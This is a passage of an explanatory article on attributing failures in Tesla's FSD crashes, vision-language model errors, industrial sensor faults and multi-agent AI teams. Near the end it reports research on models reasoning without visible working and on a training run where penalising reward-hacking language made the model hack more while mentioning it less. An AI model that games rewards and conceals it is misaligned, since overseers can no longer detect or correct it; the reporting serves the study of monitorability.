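Lowering the detector's cutoff catches more degraded scenes but causes more false alarms. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and a detector catches 95% of those minutes but gives a false alarm in 1% of clear ones. In 100,000 minutes, it gives 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones. Because about nine in ten alerts are false, drivers would soon learn to ignore them.

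That gives a company an understandable reason to make a detector less sensitive or its alerts less intrusive. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made these changes and what testing it did of their effect on drivers. It has also asked about any trade-offs in updates meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility. Uber's one-second braking delay came from the same pressure to avoid false alarms.

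The alert matters because the driver is supposed to be the backup. NHTSA's letter lists public statements that might lead a driver to expect too much of the system, including a reply in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". He was answering a post about its problems in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

Tesla began developing an update to the detector on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is weak evidence that the update fixed the problem, because affecting a crash might mean preventing it or only warning the driver slightly earlier, and even by this analysis the other six crashes would have been unaffected. NHTSA said its concern extends to the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated".

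A better detector could tell the driver to take over, but it would not help FSD find the vehicle in the glare. The three crashes therefore provide no estimate of how often the driving network would have succeeded with better images.

### Crashes that nobody could find

Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting, so the count of nine is best read as a minimum.

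This failure is especially hard to search for. A company that looks for crashes in poor visibility by searching for the car's own visibility warnings will miss the cases in which the detector missed the poor visibility, which are the cases that matter most. NHTSA's definition of a relevant crash had a similar gap at first. Its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) mentioned conditions that the vehicle had detected or that consumers had alleged. The 2026 version added conditions identified in an assessment after the crash.

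The number of crashes also doesn't show how often they happen per mile. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the miles driven each month in each mode, but a crash rate for poor visibility would require the miles driven in glare, fog and dust. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European approval, compares collision rates by road type, by whether FSD or a person was driving, and by period, but it doesn't list visibility as a category.

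Late reports make the problem worse. NHTSA received the report of the fatal crash seven months after it happened. In August 2025, the agency opened a separate inquiry into Tesla's reporting after finding numerous crashes that the company had reported several months or more after they occurred. According to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), Tesla had to report most of these crashes within one or five days. The deadline runs from when Tesla receives notice of a crash, so a long delay between a crash and its report does not by itself prove that Tesla missed it.

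Poor records also hampered NHTSA's earlier investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system. NHTSA set aside 131 of 956 crashes as indeterminate. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told the Associated Press that NHTSA had also not looked at why the cars failed to detect stopped emergency vehicles and brake for them. Some failures of attribution therefore come from the questions investigators ask and the data they receive, and would persist even if the car were perfectly modular.

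Redaction is a separate obstacle that affects the public more than the regulator. In its 2024 letter, NHTSA told Tesla that it would not normally accept redactions in the documents it requested, but Tesla can still ask the agency to keep confidential business information from the public. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of one public entry, shows the result for an April 2025 crash in Las Vegas. It lists the car's speed as 69 mph and the weather as clear, but the whole account of what happened is blacked out.

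More recent fatal crashes have the same problem. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla's report on a crash in New Jersey confirmed that driver assistance was engaged but contained redactions. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raised the same concern about three others. An engaged system did not necessarily cause the crash, and readers of a redacted report cannot tell whether it did. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained of "dangerous gaps" in the agency's data on automated driving.

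Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of them, including the crash-by-crash data and the material on "Radar Saves Us". The error counts for the visibility detector were still due in August. By early December, NHTSA had not announced any findings from the answers.

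### Explaining the car to its driver

A readable output might help a driver before a crash as well as an investigator afterwards. Kenny and colleagues (2026) tested this in a *Nature* study with a car from Motional, which develops driverless taxis. They connected the car's learned planner to concepts with names that people could understand, and showed the person at the wheel which concepts lay behind the car's behaviour. The explanations improved people's understanding of what the car would do and why (their *mental model* of it), and helped them predict its behaviour.

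Kenny and colleagues also describe the explanations as causally faithful, meaning that the named concept contributed to the decision. Better predictions by drivers cannot establish this. For example, a car might brake for traffic cones while its display reads "stopped vehicle ahead" each time, because cones and stopped vehicles often appeared together in training. A driver watching the display would get better at predicting when the car will brake, but would misunderstand why. On a road with only cones or only stopped vehicles, that driver may predict wrongly.

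To test faithfulness, researchers need to intervene on the system. For example, they can change only the score for "stopped vehicle" and see whether the planner stops braking. They also need to rule out leakage and side channels, as with concept bottleneck models.

Drivers and investigators may reasonably want different things from such a display. A driver who takes over in time has benefited, even if the explanation was slightly wrong. But if the display should have shown the cones and instead leads an engineer to retrain the vehicle detector, the repair is wasted.

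### What regulators require companies to record

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes that involve driver assistance or automated driving, whether the system is a merged network or a modular pipeline. The reports establish that a crash occurred and that a system was engaged. NHTSA must request any further detail, as it did in the July letter.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, goes further by requiring a recorder in the car. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations, and the rule does not cover supervised systems such as FSD. The recorder must log when the automated system was switched on or off, when it prompted the driver to take over, when it began an emergency manoeuvre and when it detected a collision, among other events. The manufacturer must also document how the system is meant to stay safe when something fails.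 The list of events does not require a record of which objects the system detected or where it predicted they would go.

In 2024, the UN forum for vehicle rules issued broader guidelines on automated driving, which it has used as a basis for binding rules. Under the guidelines, a manufacturer presents a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Authorities combine this with audits, tests and monitoring of cars on the road. The guidelines do not prescribe an architecture, so a company may base its case on test results for a merged network or on the properties of each stage in a pipeline.

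Tesla makes the first kind of argument in Europe. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law allows authorities to approve technology that does not fit existing rules if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe. Tesla argues from collision rates, driving tests and measures of behaviour, none of which depend on how the network is built. In the United States, NHTSA (2026) sought comments until September 30 on interim guidance for companies seeking exemptions to deploy automated vehicles commercially.

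Regulators have good reason to leave architecture out of the rules. Requiring every decision to pass through a list of objects could prevent a system from using the reflected headlights or the rolling ball described earlier, and it would not have prevented the Tempe crash. But without dictating the design, regulators could require every company to store the raw sensor data, the exact software version and any readable outputs for the seconds before a crash, and to state whether the driving commands depend on those outputs. If investigators in Tempe had had only the events that Regulation 157 lists, they would have learned when the system was on and when the operator took the wheel, but not that the software had kept changing the label it gave the woman.

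## Vision-language models: telling perception errors from reasoning errors

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. If it answers "green" when asked the colour of a red traffic light in a photograph, it may have misread the photograph, or it may have read it correctly and made a mistake afterwards. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a language model produces the answer from those numbers and the question. Nobody can read the numbers directly, but the model can also describe the image in words, and researchers have used such descriptions to separate the two kinds of error.

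Some researchers traced most of vision-language models' failures on abstract puzzles to misread images. Others found the correct visual information inside models that answered wrongly, which makes "misread" harder to define.

### Describing first and reasoning afterwards

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, studied puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. People find most of these puzzles easy, but models have scored low on them, which many researchers took as a sign of weak reasoning. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was weak perception. They point out that people also find a puzzle much harder when it is printed as lists of numbers,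 although the rule is the same.

The usual one-stage test gives a model all the images at once and marks its answer. In the two-stage test, a model first describes each image separately, so it cannot yet look for the rule that connects them. A model then solves the puzzle using the original images and the descriptions, which are the interface between the two stages.

The tests included Mini-ARC, which uses smaller grids than ARC; Bongard-LOGO, where the solver decides which of two sets of examples a drawing belongs to; and ACRE, where the solver works out which objects make a panel light up.

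| Puzzles | Model | Correct, one stage | Correct, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

In another test on ACRE, GPT-4o, the stronger model, wrote the descriptions while LLaVA-1.5 still did the reasoning. The score rose from 34.5% to 82.5%. GPT-4o working alone in one stage scored 93.0%.

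Good descriptions from GPT-4o closed 60.5 of the 71 points between LLaVA-1.5's one-stage score of 22% and GPT-4o's 93%, with no change to the model that did the reasoning. Anyone who saw only the one-stage scores would probably have concluded that GPT-4o was a far better reasoner. Wang and colleagues did not report the opposite combination, with LLaVA-1.5 describing and GPT-4o reasoning. If a strong reasoner could also have made up for poor descriptions, the gap would not be due to perception alone.

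### One puzzle, both ways

Wang and colleagues print a puzzle with this test grid, where G is green, Y is yellow, B is blue and a dot is an empty square:

```
. . G . .
G G G . .
. . . . .
. . . Y B
. . . B B
```

The position of the yellow square within its block determines how far to rotate the green shape. Suppose the examples show that yellow at the top left means a quarter turn clockwise, and yellow at the top right means a quarter turn anticlockwise. The correct answer then turns the green shape into an L:

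```
. G .
. G .
. G G
```

In a one-stage test, a model turns the shape anticlockwise instead. It may have misread the yellow square's position as the top right, or it may have read the position correctly and learned the rule the wrong way round. Both mistakes produce the same wrong grid.

In a two-stage test, the tester can compare the description of the grid with the grid itself. If the description puts the yellow square at the top right when it is actually at the top left, the model misread the image. If the description has the position right, the error probably came later. The tester can also correct the description and run the second stage again, as a radiologist can correct a score in a concept bottleneck model.

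A weakness of the method is that the model describes each image without the others, which would help show which details matter. For this puzzle, "a green shape above a small blue and yellow block" is accurate but useless for finding the solution. Wang and colleagues' prompts therefore direct the model towards features that people notice at once, such as objects, colours and shapes. This helps, but dividing the grid into a shape and a block is arguably part of solving the puzzle, so some of the improvement may come from easier reasoning rather than better perception.

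Giving the second stage the original images protects against omissions from the description, but it also lets that stage bypass the description, as the steering commands bypass the display in Mobileye's design. The model might ignore a correct description and misread the image in the second stage, so a wrong answer after a correct description doesn't prove that the reasoning was bad.

### Early errors hide later ones

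Wang and colleagues also read what the models wrote while solving a sample of the puzzles. They sorted the failures into four categories: misperceiving the examples, inferring the wrong rule, misperceiving the test image, and misapplying the rule. When a model made several errors on a puzzle, they counted only the earliest. The table merges the two perception categories into one and the two reasoning categories into another.

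| Puzzles in sample | Test | Perception errors | Reasoning errors | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, 50 | One stage | 39 | 5 | 6 |
| Mini-ARC, 50 | Two stages | 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO, 100 | One stage | 32 | 6 | 62 |
| Bongard-LOGO, 100 | Two stages | 13 | 14 | 73 |
| ACRE, 50 | One stage | 32 | 6 | 12 |
| ACRE, 50 | Two stages | 25 | 7 | 18 |
| ACRE, 50 | Two stages, GPT-4o describing | 0 | 9 | 41 |

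In the one-stage tests, perception accounted for 103 of 120 failures, or 86% (Wang and colleagues' summary figure is about 80%). Better perception would remove less than 86% of the failures, because the models could not solve many of the misread puzzles even after reading them correctly. When each model described the images for itself, perception errors fell by 41, but reasoning errors doubled from 17 to 34, so failures fell by only 24.

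Let *p* be the share of puzzles that a model misperceives, and *r* the share of correctly perceived puzzles on which its reasoning fails. If people always blame the earliest error, the share of failures that they attribute to perception is

p / [p + (1 − p)r]

When *p* is close to 1, the share of failures attributed to perception is close to 100%, however bad the reasoning is. On Mini-ARC, GPT-4o misperceived 39 of 50 puzzles, so *p* was 0.78. Its reasoning failed on 5 of the other 11, so *r* was about 0.45. Perception errors therefore account for 89% of the failures, yet without them GPT-4o would still have failed nearly half the puzzles if *r* stayed the same. Eleven puzzles is a tiny sample, but the two-stage test gives a similar *r* of 0.50 (13 of 26). GPT-4o's low score on Mini-ARC reflected both weak perception and weak reasoning, and the perception errors hid much of the weak reasoning.

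*Lost in Perception* (2026) describes the same kind of cascade in physics and geometry problems. A model misidentifies part of a diagram, applies the wrong physics to it and then calculates a wrong quantity. A checker who counted every wrong step would record three errors, although correcting the first might have prevented the other two.

Looking only at wrong answers also misses some perception errors. In *Do You See Me* (2025), researchers read the responses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best model in their tests, and found perception errors in 29.0% of the responses with a correct final answer. Other errors may have offset some of these, and some may have involved details that didn't affect the answer.

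The categories vary from study to study. *Lost in Perception* counts identifying the objects and concepts in a diagram as perception, and deriving an answer from them as reasoning. *MMErroR* (2026) adds separate categories for misapplied knowledge and misunderstood questions. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) uses a language model to classify the errors, giving it the question, the response and the correct answer. This is much cheaper than paying people to read every response, but the judging model's only evidence of where the first model went wrong is still its written response.

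### The right information, unused

Researchers can also look inside a model with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to recover some fact from the model's internal numbers. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) used probes on pictures of animals with four or five legs. A probe on one small model's vision encoder told the two apart 95.26% of the time. The whole model was right 49.71% of the time, and it almost always gave the answer that would be right for an ordinary animal. The encoder had captured the fifth leg well enough for a simple classifier to detect it, but the language model relied on what it had learned about animals.

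Under Wang and colleagues' scheme, this would be a perception error, because a model that writes "the dog has four legs" has misdescribed the picture. But a better vision encoder would hardly help.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how common such failures are. They asked two small open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the colour, material and shape of objects in photographs. At each layer of the language model, they converted the numbers for each patch of the image into a ranking of words and checked whether the correct word, such as "red", ranked above its alternatives. Both models process the image before the question, so these numbers could contain only information from the image. These checks found evidence of both the object and its correct attribute in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

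Probes make mistakes too, so Veikherman and colleagues calculated a lower bound. Let *a* be the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence, and let *b* be the same share after the researchers add visual noise to the object. If the probe comes up empty at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as it does on the noisy images, the true share of errors with unused evidence is at least

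1 − a/b

For LLaVA, *a* was 0.156, and the published bound of 77.5% implies that *b* was about 0.69. For Qwen, the bound was 61.0%. The assumption is reasonable but not certain, because the object in an ordinary photograph may give clues that noise hides. For example, the outline of a fire engine suggests red, so the probe could predict red even if the model had not encoded the colour.

The researchers then tried to correct the errors by increasing the models' attention to the part of the image that contained the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference is good support for distinguishing the two kinds of error, though about three quarters of the errors with supposedly usable evidence remained uncorrected.

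Wang and colleagues attribute most errors to perception, while Veikherman and colleagues attribute them mostly to how the model uses information it already has. The two results come from different tasks and models, but they also place the interface between perception and reasoning at different points. If a model has encoded a red light but writes "the light is green", it has made a perception error if the interface is the written description, but not if the interface is the vision encoder's output. This choice also affects what gets repaired, because developers who read "86% perception errors" might build a better encoder when the fault is in the language model.

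A probe can read information from a model's internal states even if the model doesn't use that information to answer. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested reliance directly by exchanging internal states. Across three models and twelve benchmarks, they could read the evidence for the correct answer from the middle layers, but they had to exchange states in the late layers to change the answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that deep layers often attend to the right part of an image even when the answer is wrong. In one of its examples, the model connected "Logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often appear together in text, and having the image didn't correct the mistake.

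### Taking the picture away

Poor perception can lower a model's score on a visual benchmark, but a model can also score high without using the visual input. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage: The Illusion of Visual Understanding*, gave four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six benchmarks without the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy.

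Asadi and colleagues describe MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, as having four options per question, so random guessing would get 25% right. GPT-5.1 got 48% right without the images and 76% with them. Part of the 48% is luck, and the rest must come from the wording of the questions, general knowledge or test questions that had leaked into the training data.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test, it beat every frontier model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. This is another example of shortcut learning, but here the shortcut was in the questions rather than the X-rays.

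To measure vision more fairly, they deleted every question that any of three models had answered correctly without seeing the image, which left about a quarter of the questions. On the remaining questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68.8% to 23.2%. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell only from 81.0% to 72.8%.

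These cleaned scores probably make the models look worse than they are. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), so the filter deletes many questions that do require the image. It also keeps the questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer, which may explain why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the scores as absolute measures. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own count of 2,190 questions, out of 4,751, that at least one of five models answered correctly without the image.

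How much a model needs the image depends heavily on the benchmark. *MMGist* (2026) found that recent models could answer 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a set about science diagrams, from the text alone. But in *Seeing without Looking* (2026), LLaVA's accuracy on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions fell from 94% to 50% without the image, because it answered "no" every time. When researchers blacked out only part of the image, accuracy fell to 88% or 78%, depending on how much they covered. So the model used the image, but could often answer correctly with part of it covered.

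Altering an image is often more informative than removing it, because researchers know how the answer should change. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) edited classic visual illusions so that the usual answer became wrong, but many models still gave it. They had recognised the illusion without comparing the lengths of the lines in the edited image.

The best models have since improved. Rao (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* that Google's latest model scored 87% on ERQA, a test of spatial and physical reasoning about images, ahead of every other frontier model. That score doesn't separate perception from reasoning, and Rao gives no score without the images. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) found in May that strong models were still well behind people on its visual reasoning tests, with perception and reasoning errors together accounting for about 90% of the mistakes.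 The detailed percentages from GPT-4o and the small open models should not be applied to today's frontier models. Outsiders can repeat Wang and colleagues' two-stage test on a commercial model, but usually only its developer can run the probes, which need access to the model's internal numbers.

### Can anyone trust the written reasoning?

Wang and colleagues' four categories depend on what the models wrote while they worked. If a model wrongly writes "the yellow square is at the top right", a reader will record a perception error. That label is correct only if the sentence reflects what led to the answer.

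When Asadi and colleagues tested models without images, the models wrote fluent descriptions of pictures that did not exist, then reasoned from them, often to the correct answer. These descriptions looked no different from descriptions of real images, so a detailed account of an X-ray in a model's reasoning is poor evidence that the model used the X-ray. *Mirage Probes* (2026) argues that nobody can tell from the output alone whether a model ignored an image it did receive, and compares responses with and without the image instead. Even then, matching answers don't prove that the model ignored the image, because the image may have confirmed what the question already suggested.

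Written reasoning can be wrong even without images. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examined school mathematics problems, where a program can check each step, and found that correct answers often came with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems. Long reasoning can also cause perception errors as well as record them. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) tested how well Qwen2.5-VL-7B could judge statements about an image at different points in its reasoning. Its accuracy fell almost to chance as the reasoning went on. A model might therefore describe a grid correctly at the start and misread it later, and a reader who trusted the opening description would mistake the later perception error for a reasoning error.

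Newer models may also leave the important step out of their written reasoning. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is mainly about catching AI agents that misbehave, but the same ability makes ordinary mistakes harder to trace, because the step that failed may not be written down. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the announcement, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026)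 found that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening faster than they had expected.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of what it did. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for *reward hacking* (getting a high score by exploiting the scoring rather than doing the task) applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was shielded from the penalty, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

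The experiment concerned cheating, not misread images, but a similar penalty could plausibly affect perception errors. If a developer penalised a vision-language model whenever its reasoning contained a wrong description, the model might learn to read images more accurately or to describe less of them, and a reader would count fewer perception errors in either case.

Testers can avoid relying on the model's own account by changing the description and checking whether the answer changes. In the rotation puzzle, they could give the second stage only the description, with the yellow square moved from the top left to the top right. If the answer now has the shape turning the other way, it depended on that part of the description. If not, the second stage either ignored the yellow square or got the rule wrong, and testers can't reliably learn which from the model's explanation. Without the images,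 though, the second stage can't recover details the description left out.

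## Tracing failures through industrial sensors and teams of AI agents

It can be hard to tell which part of a system failed, even when the parts are separate. This can happen in factories and waterworks, which have long kept their sensors, data links and monitoring software apart, and in the many newer AI systems that consist of several language models sending each other readable messages. Finding the faulty part is easier when someone can check its output against an independent value, or replace that output and rerun the rest of the system.

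### Process, instrument or data path

Suppose the software that monitors a water tank receives a higher level reading than it predicted. The process may have changed (e.g. a pump is filling the tank), the sensor may be faulty (e.g. it has drifted upwards), or the data path from the sensor to the software may have corrupted the reading (e.g. by resending an old value). A filling tank needs an operator, a drifting sensor needs a technician and a resent value needs a software engineer, so if the cause is misidentified, the wrong person is sent.

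Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, compared dedicated detectors with language models on this task. The detectors come from a companion paper, Klymenko's *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (2026). They first learn σ, the usual size of the noise in a channel. A simple filter then predicts each new reading from earlier ones, and *z* is the gap between the reading and the prediction, measured in units of the expected error. One detector keeps a running total of these gaps:

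gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

The detector raises an alarm when its running total exceeds 8. If readings stay 2.5 units above the prediction, the total rises by 2 each time and triggers the alarm at the fifth reading. After a single noisy reading, the total falls back to zero. A second total detects drops below the prediction in the same way.

After the first alarm, the system waits for 40 more readings and then works through a fixed list of rules. Six identical readings in a row indicate a stuck sensor. A series of readings that exactly repeats earlier values indicates a data-path fault, because real noise almost never repeats exactly. If the level changes and stays changed, the system checks whether the process could have moved that fast. The pump in Klymenko's simulated tank can change the level by at most 0.075 cm per second. With a margin for noise, the rule attributes the change to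 the sensor if the level moves by more than about 1.6 cm in five seconds. A lasting jump of 4 cm in one second would be attributed to the sensor, but a rise of 4 cm over a minute could be a real change in the water level.

A slowly drifting sensor defeats these rules. The reading is

y = x + b + noise

where *x* is the true level and *b* is the sensor's error. A slow rise in *x* and an equally slow rise in *b* produce the same readings, so no test on that channel alone can tell them apart better than chance. In simulations, the detectors noticed 207 drifts but attributed only two of them to the instrument, and they called 176 of them process changes. With a second channel that measured how fast the level was really changing, they attributed 198 of 213 drifts correctly. For a real tank, this could be a pair of flow meters. If the level reading climbs while the meters show no net inflow, the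 sensor is drifting. The second channel is useful for the same reason as the parent's borrowed thermometer, which is that the fault in the first instrument does not affect it.

### The test on 260 incidents

Klymenko took a single channel and drew 20 simulated incidents of each of 13 fault types from those the detectors had noticed. He then asked four language models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, to name each incident's cause. In one test, the models received the detectors' evidence, such as the number of outliers, without the verdict. In another, they received only the raw readings. The table shows how many incidents the detectors and two of the models attributed correctly.

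| Attributed by | Information | Process (of 60) | Instrument (of 100) | Data path (of 100) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors | Readings | 54 | 80 | 100 | 90.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Evidence | 38 | 87 | 29 | 59.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | Evidence | 55 | 61 | 20 | 52.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Readings | 0 | 99 | 0 | 38.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | Readings | 55 | 43 | 9 | 41.2% |

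When given the evidence, the smaller Qwen model scored highest of the four. All the models did poorly on data-path faults, even when the evidence listed missing or impossible values. When given the raw readings, the four models scored between 5.4% and 41.2%. The smaller Qwen model scored 38.1%, but it answered "instrument" for 259 of the 260 incidents. Always giving that answer would have scored 38.5%, so its score shows no ability to distinguish the causes.

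The detectors' 20 errors on instrument faults were probably almost all drifts, since the sample contained exactly 20 of those. Apart from the drifts, the 90% figure probably overstates their accuracy, because Klymenko designed both the detectors and the simulated faults, and the faults have the same signatures that the rules look for. When he added artificial faults to recordings from a real water-circulation rig, the detectors caught 80.8% of them and attributed 84.5% of those correctly. The language models he tested were also far weaker than the frontier models of late 2026. The comparison is a good reason not to let a small local model overrule the detectors, but it does not show how a frontier model would do.

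Klymenko also had the models explain the detectors' diagnoses to operators in plain language. Automatic checks accepted 1,296 of 1,300 explanations because each named the same cause as the detectors and used only numbers from the evidence. But the detectors had identified the wrong cause in 26 incidents, and every accepted explanation of those incidents repeated the mistake. A clear explanation therefore gave the operator no additional reason to believe the diagnosis.

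### Repairing one part of a captioning system at a time

Each of Klymenko's incidents had one planted cause, but in a chain of learned components, several parts can contribute to the same error. For example, Nushi and colleagues' image-captioning system wrote a caption about a blender that was not in the picture. The word detector listed "blender" with a low score of 0.57, the language model built an implausible sentence around the word, and the ranker selected that sentence despite the low score. Reading these intermediate results does not settle which part to blame, because all three did something wrong.

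Nushi and colleagues therefore ran the repair test described earlier on 1,000 images, correcting one part at a time. They limited each repair to the information available to that part. People who corrected the language model's sentences did not see the photograph, because the language model had no access to it.

| Repaired part | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Word detector | 68.0% |
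| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The three separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points from repairing everything, but the parts are less independent than these averages suggest because some repairs did harm. When people corrected only the activities in the word list, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%. Correcting only the objects raised it to 69.1%, more than correcting both objects and activities. Correcting activities made only a small difference in both cases, but the researchers could see a reason for it in individual captions. Given the right activity words, the language model sometimes produced nonsense such as "a woman holding an office", and the teddy bear in glasses was a similar case.

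A repair can also fail because the fault lies in an earlier component. The ranker only chooses among existing captions, so even a perfect one could not have helped with the 19.2% of images for which none of the ten best candidates was satisfactory.

The full experiment cost $1,850, so this kind of test need not be expensive. However, the experiment measured the benefit of nearly perfect human corrections, and a realistic software update would achieve less.

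### Assigning blame in teams of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web or running code. In a team of agents, one may plan the work, another gather information and a third check the result. They communicate in ordinary language, so it seems that an error should be easy to trace to the agent that made it.

Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025, tested whether language models could trace the source of failure in 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Experts labelled each run with the agent responsible and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step whose correction alone would have made the run succeed. Language models then read the log and tried to identify both. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the original methods found the right step in 25.5% of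 the runs by automatically assembled teams and 8.8% of the runs by hand-designed teams.

The best published results have since risen to about 52% and 28%. In *AgenTracer*, researchers trained a small model on failures whose causes they had established by planting errors and replaying runs. It beat much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a further improvement, but every method tested was still much better at identifying the agent than the step.

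Failures in Who&When are hard to trace partly because the logs record what each agent wrote but not what it received. Suppose an agent reports that a file does not exist. If its instructions contained the right file name, the agent made the mistake, but if they contained the wrong name, an earlier agent did. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that at least 21% of the Who&When failures cannot be reliably attributed from outputs alone. They collected 220 new failures with complete records, which are closer to the stage-by-stage logs from the Uber crash, and then removed some of the information to see how much it mattered.

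| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Inputs, outputs and system details | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same, plus the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Recording the inputs and system details helped a lot, but even with all the information available, the method chose the wrong step two times out of three.

Some of those wrong answers may be reasonable, because the labels are debatable. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently labeled 289 runs disagreed about the failing steps in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an expert might expect the team to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. The paper concludes that models do much better than earlier scores suggested, since repeated sampling recovered many of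 the experts' different answers. This is a fair criticism of relying on a single label, although several guesses also give a model more chances to match an expert by luck.

The rule for assigning blame also matters. If one agent invents a fact and a checking agent fails to notice, Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. This helps someone improving the checker, but a developer who wants fewer invented facts needs to know which agent invented the fact.

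Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failures by customer-service agents and looked for an action that made the task impossible to complete. They found one in only 66 (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent gave up, and by convention the label went to the point where it stopped. On some sets of such failures, always naming the last step is right 67–96% of the time, even though it involves reading none of the log. On the hand-designed teams in Who&When, the same rule is right only 12% of the time, but that is still better than the original methods' 8.8%. A high score can therefore come from a shortcut in the labels, as with the X-ray classifiers.

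### Replaying a run with one action changed

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a log is not enough to establish what caused a failure, because an event that only accompanied the failure may look the same as one that produced it. They recommend restoring the run to an earlier point, changing one thing and letting it continue, much as Nushi and colleagues did with captions.

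Several groups now plant errors in runs so that the cause of each failure is known. *Who&When Pro* replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and then inserts one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps the run only if the error turned success into failure, which gives 12,326 failures with a known cause. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

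Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, started from natural failures instead. Their agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock in a simulated online shop. For each of 62 failed runs, another model read the log, picked a step and proposed a replacement action. The software restored the shop to its state before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue. Because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt anyway, they also reran it from the same point with its original action, five times in each condition:

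repair = (successes with the new action − successes with the original action) / 5

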